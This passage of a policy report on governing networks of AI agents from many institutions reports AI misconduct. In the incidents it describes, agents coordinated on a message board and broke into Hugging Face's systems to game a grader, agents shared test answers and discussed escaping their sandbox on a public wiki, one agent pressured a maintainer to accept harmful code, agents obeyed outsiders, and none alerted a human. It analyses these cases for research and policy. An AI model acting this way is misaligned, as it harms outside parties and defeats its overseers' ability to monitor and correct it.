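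Only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part until one showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked. Hundreds then switched from other projects within hours. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results carefully.

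| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain infrastructure or login details that the group could use | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent assigned the work, or the group had divided it up | 25 |
| To have the software they were attacking restarted | 25 |
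| To help other agents | 21 |

Most of these agents expected the attack to help with their own tasks, and only a quarter joined because of an assignment or a division of work. Messages from other agents also influenced them less directly. Many recognised that the attack was outside what OpenAI had asked them to do, and some used the others' behaviour as a reason to go ahead. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

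The same respect for the group occasionally stopped an agent from acting. One agent found that it could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the board for permission. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. A different agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. But ethical doubts seldom changed what an agent did.

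No agent alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some of them reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a human and didn't look for one. A few took their concerns to the message board instead. These agents treated the board as the authority to report to, although OpenAI, the principal of every agent on the board, had never given it any authority.

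The attack ended without any decision by the group. At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until July 20.

### Public repositories and wikis

Agents built by another developer have coordinated in a similar way. In early August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressured the volunteer maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code during a cybersecurity test. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation) adds that agents in separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers this less serious than the OpenAI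 case. It does show that agents can coordinate without a package store like OpenAI's, using any place where one run leaves something that another can read.

In September, Reuters reported that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a public German-language wiki for programmers. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) says the agents were OpenAI's and were working on a test of web research. Over six weeks, they shared test answers and discussed how to escape their restrictions. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 names the agents gave themselves, though one agent could have used several.

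Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI knew about the activity for weeks before the public did. The company says the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. If so, the wiki case is better evidence of a general tendency than a second case involving the same agents would be, because the task and the meeting place were both different. The activity also directly affected an outsider, the wiki's operator, who spent hours cleaning up. Reuters later reported that agents had used at least ten more sites, and one of the researchers warned that nobody knows how many others there are.

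### Agents that served different people

In each of these cases, the agents that coordinated had the same developer and were working on tests run by that developer or by someone else. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to a network with several principals. For two weeks, agents running models from two developers served different people in a shared laboratory environment, where they had email, a chat server and persistent memory. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents, and some tried to make them misbehave.

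Some agents obeyed people they didn't work for or gave them private information, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In the oxygen case, obeying an outsider would mean the hospital's agent changing an order because somebody at the supplier asked it to. The study can't show how often this would happen without provocation, but it suggests that having separate owners doesn't by itself stop agents from picking up unsafe practices from each other.

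### How well do the explanations hold up?

Anderson draws several lessons from these incidents. The best supported is that misbehaviour can be highly correlated, so when one copy of a model goes wrong in a particular situation, others are likely to go wrong too. More than 90% of the agents already on the board joined the attack. Participation jumped after one agent succeeded, which also suggests that messages helped cause the jump, because agents misbehaving independently would probably not have switched within the same few hours.

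It is harder to say how much the messages changed the agents' willingness to misbehave. About 95% of the attackers ran the same unreleased research model, and most agents on the board had probably been looking for ways to cheat before they found it. Anderson also makes this point, and suggests that the others' example may only have helped agents justify what they were already doing. Researchers could test this by giving copies of the model the same impossible tasks without the board and counting how many try to break into other companies' systems.

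Training agents to work together may also teach them to defer to other agents. Agents accepted assignments, obeyed vetoes and gave up their own chances when others pressed them, which is good evidence that they deferred, but the evidence that training caused this is weaker. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to one another through an official tool, and it trained the research model particularly for persistence and collaboration. It believes that agents generalised from the tool to improvised channels. In one training run that it reviewed, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

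This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, but the company didn't compare the model with one that had no training in collaboration. The research model was also in training while the first message board existed, so it may have learned from the board. Anthropic's agents coordinated too, and Anderson suspects they had similar training, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

Anderson's third claim, that groups of rogue agents will tend towards more ambitious goals, has the least support. The argument is that agents with ambitious goals need more help, so they are more likely to form groups and recruit others. The agents on OpenAI's board did look for help when they were stuck. But they were stuck because their tasks were impossible, and their goal throughout was to pass a test. Anderson accepts that the evidence is mixed and expects the tendency to grow as models improve.

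The agents did become willing to do more for that goal. They began by asking for ideas and ended by breaking into another company. Leech and Fraser see a drive for power in the 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or login details, but nearly all the agents in that sample also wanted information about the grader, so many of them may have wanted access only to help them pass. The harm to Hugging Face was the same either way, so for a company that might be the next target, it is probably more useful to ask what agents will do when they are stuck than whether their goals are becoming more ambitious.

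Anderson also argues that clearing out such groups will favour the most persistent ones, and notes that the board came back after OpenAI erased it. However, the agent that started the July board was on a new test run and found the method for itself. Unchanged conditions explain the board's return better, since OpenAI again gave new agents impossible tasks and a shared place to write.

### Would this happen between institutions?

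None of these cases shows unplanned coordination between agents deployed by different institutions. OpenAI ran its agents with several safeguards off to measure the most they could do. In its later experiments, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it had the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. That is encouraging, but the result covers only break-ins, and agents can coordinate harmfully without them.

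Wijk and colleagues mention reports that agents at other companies improvised message boards, but they mention no reports of a board shared by agents from different companies. In 2025, a hacking group divided a spying campaign among many Claude agents, but people designed that coordination. The closest example of unplanned coordination between institutions is still the rise in margins at German petrol stations that used pricing software.

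Some of the conditions behind OpenAI's board could easily arise among hospitals. Suppose forty hospitals buy their agents from one company, and a software error makes an insurer's new form reject every order for portable oxygen. All forty agents face the same problem, and all can write in the comments field of a supplier's shared order system. If one agent finds that the form accepts orders marked as emergencies and leaves a note about it there, the others might well mark their orders as emergencies too. Every patient would get a unit, and each hospital would see only that its agent had solved a problem, but the supplier couldn't tell which orders were real emergencies.

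## Who can govern agents that belong to many institutions?

In the case of the false emergency orders, the supplier would have no authority over the forty hospitals' agents, and each hospital would find little wrong with its own. Checking agents one at a time is worthwhile, but it would miss this problem and wouldn't identify who could fix it.

### Safe agents can form an unsafe group

Developers want an agent to accept correction, a property called *corrigibility*. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that individually corrigible agents can lose this property as a group. In their model, an agent can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. An agent that is unsure whether its action would help has a reason to wait, because the person knows more. But the person sometimes chooses badly, so a very confident agent would rather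 act immediately.

In one example, a marketing manager oversees two agents that each control an advertising campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 (in arbitrary units) and the other to lose 0.48, but neither is certain. An agent on its own expects 0.49 from asking the manager and 0.48 from launching immediately, so it asks. When both agents are active, the manager can also choose to run only the other agent's campaign. Each agent expects that to lose money and can prevent it by launching without asking. Both agents launching without asking is the only stable outcome, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own choice.

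Whether an agent waits depends on how confident it is. Suppose its estimate of its action's value has an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent waits if μ is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). When σ and β are both 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5. In a group, μ has to measure the value that the agent's action would add to the other agents' actions. If a campaign is worth 0.40 alone but brings in another 0.15 when the other campaign is also running, an agent that expects the other to launch values its own launch at 0.55. This is above the upper limit, so the agent doesn't ask. If the campaigns' joint value is the sum of their separate values, agents that would wait alone also wait in a group of any size.

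An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example closer to separate institutions, in which two nations' agents detect the same cyber threat. Each nation gets 6 if both agents wait for their officials and 3 if both act immediately. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent's best choice is therefore whatever it expects the other to do. Two hospitals' agents could be in a similar position if both want the last portable oxygen unit, and each might reserve it before a nurse has approved the order.

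These are mathematical results with invented payoffs, and nobody has shown how often language models behave this way. The agents in the model can't talk to each other, and in the cyber example a credible promise to wait would help both nations. The advertising agents started close to the limit of 0.5, so less confident agents might still wait. However, Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under several other ways of combining the agents' actions.

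Adding a second agent as a check can also make a system seem safer than it is. Suppose two agents review every oxygen order and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of dangerous orders get past both, but if they share a model and miss the same orders, 10% do. Testing each agent separately would show a 10% miss rate in either case. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) finds that existing tools check a single agent or a single step, and that none can certify how reliable a combined system will be.

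### Controls at each level of governance

Who can apply a control depends on which rules the agents share. The table uses the three levels from Reid and colleagues.

| Level | Who can act | Examples of controls | What nobody covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs every agent | That company | Required forms, permission checks at every step, a shutdown that reaches every sub-agent | An accepted way to test the whole system; shared records of minor failures |
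| Separate companies accept common rules | Each company for its own agents, and the exchange for what passes between them | Agreed definitions, joint tests, linked logs, cooling-off periods | Making different vendors' identity systems work together |
| No common rules | Each company for its own agents, plus any voluntary groups | Narrow permissions, treating every outside agent as untrusted | Monitoring or pausing the network as a whole |

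A company that runs all the agents can do a lot with simple measures. Reid and colleagues describe a chatbot that passes a travel request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The request doesn't mention the departure airport, so the booking agent guesses and buys a ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, an empty airport field makes the booking agent ask before buying. In the oxygen case, a required field for the walking test could have made the hospital's agent share the one fact the insurer needed.

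Full authority only helps if somebody uses it in time. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share a chat and files, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The operator banned o3 for spreading false information, but only after it had done so for months. Companies can test their own reviewers by adding known errors to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

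When separate companies join an exchange, the exchange needs powers that no member has. It can require both agents to confirm the terms before a deal becomes final, and then hold the deal for a day so that people can cancel it. It can also combine the members' logs into one record, with each member signing its own part. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records. This suggests that companies can look for problems together without pooling all their data.

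The exchange also has to enforce limits on shared resources. A hospital that tells its agent to take only its fair share of delivery slots will lose slots to hospitals that don't. In simulations of fisheries and pastures that Reid and colleagues cite, language models usually depleted the resource quickly even though a sustainable strategy was available. A quota for each hospital would work better than asking hospitals to show restraint.

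Collusion is harder for an exchange to deal with, because the members profit from it. If suppliers' agents keep oxygen prices high, the suppliers have no reason to report it, and the patients who pay aren't members. An exchange that earns a percentage of every sale might have little reason to object either. So the rules need to protect outsiders, and somebody other than the members should probably check that the rules do this.

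Reid and colleagues describe two options for a company whose agent works in an open network. The company can give the agent so few powers that an outsider can't do much harm through it, which suits a service that answers standard questions. Or it can give the agent broad powers and join voluntary systems for identity and reputation. They call the second approach *polycentric governance* because several independent authorities each govern part of the network. Most of these systems are immature, but those for payments are further along. For example, Mastercard's Australian service lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase.

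But a voluntary system doesn't cover agents whose owners don't join, and people harmed by those agents may not know whom to contact. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack without any standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible. OpenAI had separately noticed strange activity in its own test. The companies traced the attack to its source only when they connected their investigations.

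### Markets with entry rules and circuit breakers

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, who put forward the patchwork hypothesis, propose that agents trade inside controlled markets at least partly sealed off from the rest of the economy. Each market's operator would decide who may enter, record what agents do and control what passes in and out. An agent might have to name an accountable owner, pass safety tests and build a reputation before it can take on risky work.

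The operator could also demand a deposit. The earlier supplier earns $100 from an honest delivery and $400 if it keeps the insurer's payment and delivers nothing. If it would also lose a deposit of more than $300 by cheating, it earns more by delivering, even if the two never trade again. But a supplier with 50 open orders would need to set aside more than $15,000. A national company can do this easily, while a small local one may have to turn orders away. Relying on reputation has a similar drawback, because new suppliers haven't built one yet.

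A *circuit breaker* pauses trade when activity becomes abnormal. Suppose an insurer lowers its price slightly and thousands of customers' agents switch to it within minutes. When it raises the price again, they all move to the next-cheapest insurer, which then raises its price too. A pause or a compulsory delay gives people time to intervene. Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers, and Reid and colleagues mention the crash of 2010, when algorithmic trading helped to briefly wipe out roughly $1 trillion in share value.

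Pauses are more dangerous in some markets than in others. Investors can usually wait an hour to sell a share, but a patient running out of oxygen can't wait for a market to reopen. An exchange would need a separate route for emergencies, and the forty hospitals' agents have already shown how agents might abuse one. Reid and colleagues also recommend hiding the exact triggers so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. This is sensible, but a supplier would then find it harder to tell whether the operator had suspended it fairly.

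Researchers have tested only parts of this proposal. The Magentic Marketplace and Diagon experiments show that a market's rules strongly affect how well agents trade, but neither tested whether entry rules and circuit breakers can contain a dangerous group of agents. The proposal also gives the operator a lot of power, since a supplier the operator excludes could lose most of its customers.

### AI systems that check one another

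Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas would rather divide power among AI systems with different roles, as constitutions divide it among branches of government. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm. In the oxygen case, one agent could propose an order, another could argue for the patient, and a third could decide between them under published rules. The roles would stay the same even if somebody replaced the models, just as a court continues when a judge retires.

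The case for this is strongest where there is more to check than people can read. But a checker needs its own evidence. In Han's simulation, penalties didn't help if audits couldn't tell true reports from false ones. A patient's advocate couldn't do its job with only the insurer's summary. It would need to see the walking test and, ideally, talk with the patient.

The checker also has to make different mistakes from the agent it checks, and using another developer's model doesn't guarantee that. It has to raise objections too, unlike the agents on OpenAI's message board, none of which alerted a person. An AI court would therefore need a simple way to reach a human, and somebody with the authority to act on its reports.

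Checking also takes time and money. A hospital may accept three extra agents to check a disputed $5,000 device but not a box of tubing. Whoever appoints the checkers gains influence. If the insurer pays for the agent that decides appeals, the patient has good reason to doubt its decisions. Researchers have tested reviewers and audits in small groups, but Evans and colleagues' larger system of institutions is still a proposal.

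### Identity and incident reports

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) propose a system that lets agents report harm caused by other agents. A developer can monitor its own agent but may never learn what happened after the agent's message reached another company. The agent that received the message might notice the harm first. The system would include tools for collecting evidence and filing reports, filters that remove worthless reports, and a way to analyse and respond to the rest. They compare it with whistleblower programmes in finance and public systems for reporting traffic offences.

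The filters matter because when harm is rare, most reports can be false even if agents seldom make mistakes. Suppose agents have a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. If agents report 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly report only 1% of the others, investigators receive 90 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one report in a hundred is correct. A dishonest supplier could make this worse by filing false complaints about its competitors.

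Reports are of little use unless investigators can find the agent's owner. A registry could link every agent to a responsible company, but it could also reveal which patients deal with which clinics. One compromise is to give each agent a number and have an independent body keep the owner's name private until an investigator has good grounds to ask for it. This protects privacy only if that body is honest and secure against hackers. A careful criminal would not register, so the registry would work best if shops and hospitals refused to deal with unregistered agents. But this would exclude people who can't afford registration or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

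Similar systems work well for software flaws, which suggests the idea is practical. But reports of agent failures are still scarce. According to Reid and colleagues, public databases mostly contain dramatic cases that have already become public, while companies don't disclose the smaller failures they find internally. These smaller failures are probably the most useful for preventing accidents.

### Changing what the agents share

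Each of these proposals changes the conditions in which agents meet. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) make the general case for this approach, using the example of a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and only the ten that carry on come home with a catch, so fewer captains will turn back the next time. Similarly, well-behaved agents can lose out to agents that ignore the rules, and owners may then replace the well-behaved ones.

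Bariach and Law call a group of agents an *unruly swarm* when nobody could predict its behaviour from the alignment of the individual agents. They think safer agents make a safer network, but argue that developers should invest as seriously in the environment as in the agents, partly because no environment will contain only well-aligned agents.

In the harbour, the obvious remedy is a fine large enough to make up for the offenders who escape. If inspectors catch one boat in five, the fine must be more than five times the profit from the offence. The same calculation applies to agents, but only if someone can find their owners and make them pay. Other remedies don't rely on punishment. For example, a supplier could close the comments field where the hospitals' agents left advice for one another, or have a person read it.

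This approach has more evidence behind it than the other proposals, though the evidence is indirect. A new message board appeared after OpenAI erased the first one without changing the conditions that had led to it, and agents passed on self-spreading goals less often when the goals weren't in their standing instructions. These results show that the environment affects how agents behave, but not that anyone can design a safe one for a large network. Closing shared spaces can also prevent useful work, since the agents on EinsteinArena set mathematical records by using a public forum.

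Somebody also has to decide how the environment should change. Bariach and Law draw on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people could escape disorder only by giving up some freedom to a sovereign. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) instead expects several sovereigns, with a few large platforms each governing their own agents strictly and nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. If the hospital's agent runs on one platform and the supplier's on another, each platform might blame the other for a bad order. Baronchelli would prefer to divide powers among different institutions, as existing markets do, and asks whether somebody harmed by many agents could find anyone able to remedy the harm. At present, that depends mostly on laws written for people and single products.

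### Who is liable when several agents cause one harm?

Suppose the patient goes home with only a concentrator, tries to walk to her daughter's flat and collapses. The agents aren't legal persons, so she would have to sue the companies behind them. The hospital would say that it passed on every fact the form required, the insurer that it applied the policy, and the supplier that it delivered what the others ordered. Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation*. Better logs would show what each agent did, but there may have been no decisive mistake to find.

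Many legal systems have some form of joint liability, under which she could recover the full amount from one responsible company and leave it to claim a share from the others. This protects her if one of them is bankrupt. But she would normally still have to show that the company she sues did something wrong or sold something defective.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes the second route easier. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Victims don't have to prove negligence, and companies responsible for the same damage are jointly liable. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people connect to it. This seems to fit agents well, since a supplier that sells an ordering agent should expect insurers' agents to talk to it. However,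 the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a patient whose only harm is having to stay indoors without a portable unit would have no claim.

Legal scholars disagree about how much new law agents need. The journal version of *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that the incentives, monitoring and penalties used to control human agents may fail with AI agents, which make decisions people can't interpret, at great speed and scale. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and hold somebody liable for them. Desai (2026) counters that ordinary software design already addresses several such worries, arguably better than the law disciplines people. For example, a supplier's server can reject any order above $10,000, whatever a hospital's agent has decided, while the threat of a lawsuit only discourages an employee from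 making the same mistake.

Desai's argument is convincing for actions that one server can recognise as forbidden, but weaker for harm that arises from many permitted actions. No single order in the forty hospitals' rush would break a spending limit, so a server that accepted them all would be working correctly. The two positions can therefore complement each other, with software enforcing the clear limits and liability covering some of the remaining harm.

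### Does competition law cover tacit collusion?

Competition law usually doesn't stop companies' pricing agents from keeping prices high if the companies have made no agreement. American law forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law forbids agreements and "concerted practices", which require some contact between the firms. Both generally allow a company to watch its rivals' public prices and respond to them. Petrol stations whose software learns that price cuts are unprofitable may therefore charge customers more without breaking these rules.

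If competing suppliers' agents discussed prices and agreed on minimums, as agents did in Anthropic's pricing experiment, the suppliers could hardly defend themselves by saying that software made the agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm's conduct, just as it is for an employee's. But American prosecutors might find it harder to prove that a company joined a conspiracy if none of its staff knew about it.

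Some newer laws focus on shared software. A California law in force since January 2026 restricts "common pricing algorithms", which use competitors' data to influence the prices of two or more firms. It could apply if several oxygen suppliers used the same pricing service. It would be much harder to apply if each supplier had its own agent and the agents only read one another's public prices.

Legislators could ban high prices that result from tacit collusion, but courts would then have to decide what the competitive price would have been and distinguish collusion from honest firms matching their rivals' prices. It may be easier to change what the agents can see, for instance by keeping losing bids secret. But buyers would then learn less about the market, and regulators would lose some public evidence of collusion unless the exchange shared the bids with them.

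### American standards and European rules

In the United States, the standards agency NIST has started working on agents but can't order anyone to follow its advice. Besides the concept paper on identity and authorisation, in February 2026 it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards, open protocols and research on security. Voluntary standards can become binding if hospitals and governments require them in contracts. They are also slow to develop, and large companies can afford to send more engineers to the meetings than small ones.

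The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, considers its enforcement powers sufficient for agents but hasn't yet brought a case over an autonomous one, according to the technology news site Forkast. Singapore published a voluntary governance framework specifically for agents in January 2026.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it regulates AI systems and the models behind them, not networks. Forkast notes that the Act doesn't define agentic AI and that the EU's AI Office has issued no specific guidance on it. An agent can still fall under the Act, for instance if it helps decide who may receive essential public services. But the strictest duties, which are for high-risk systems, don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

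The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that legislators took the definition of a serious incident from the rules for AI systems without adapting it to models. An incident counts if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only the last criterion could plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face.

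Gradual harm fits the definition even less well. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* argues that the rules need to cover both failures that cascade between systems and those that accumulate over many small events. If hundreds of patients each lost a few days of walking because their insurers' and suppliers' agents kept settling on the cheaper machine, probably no single order would count as serious. Regulators could ask companies to report such patterns as well as single events, but an insurer sees only its own patients. The reports would have to come from an exchange, or from a public body with the right to combine the companies' records.
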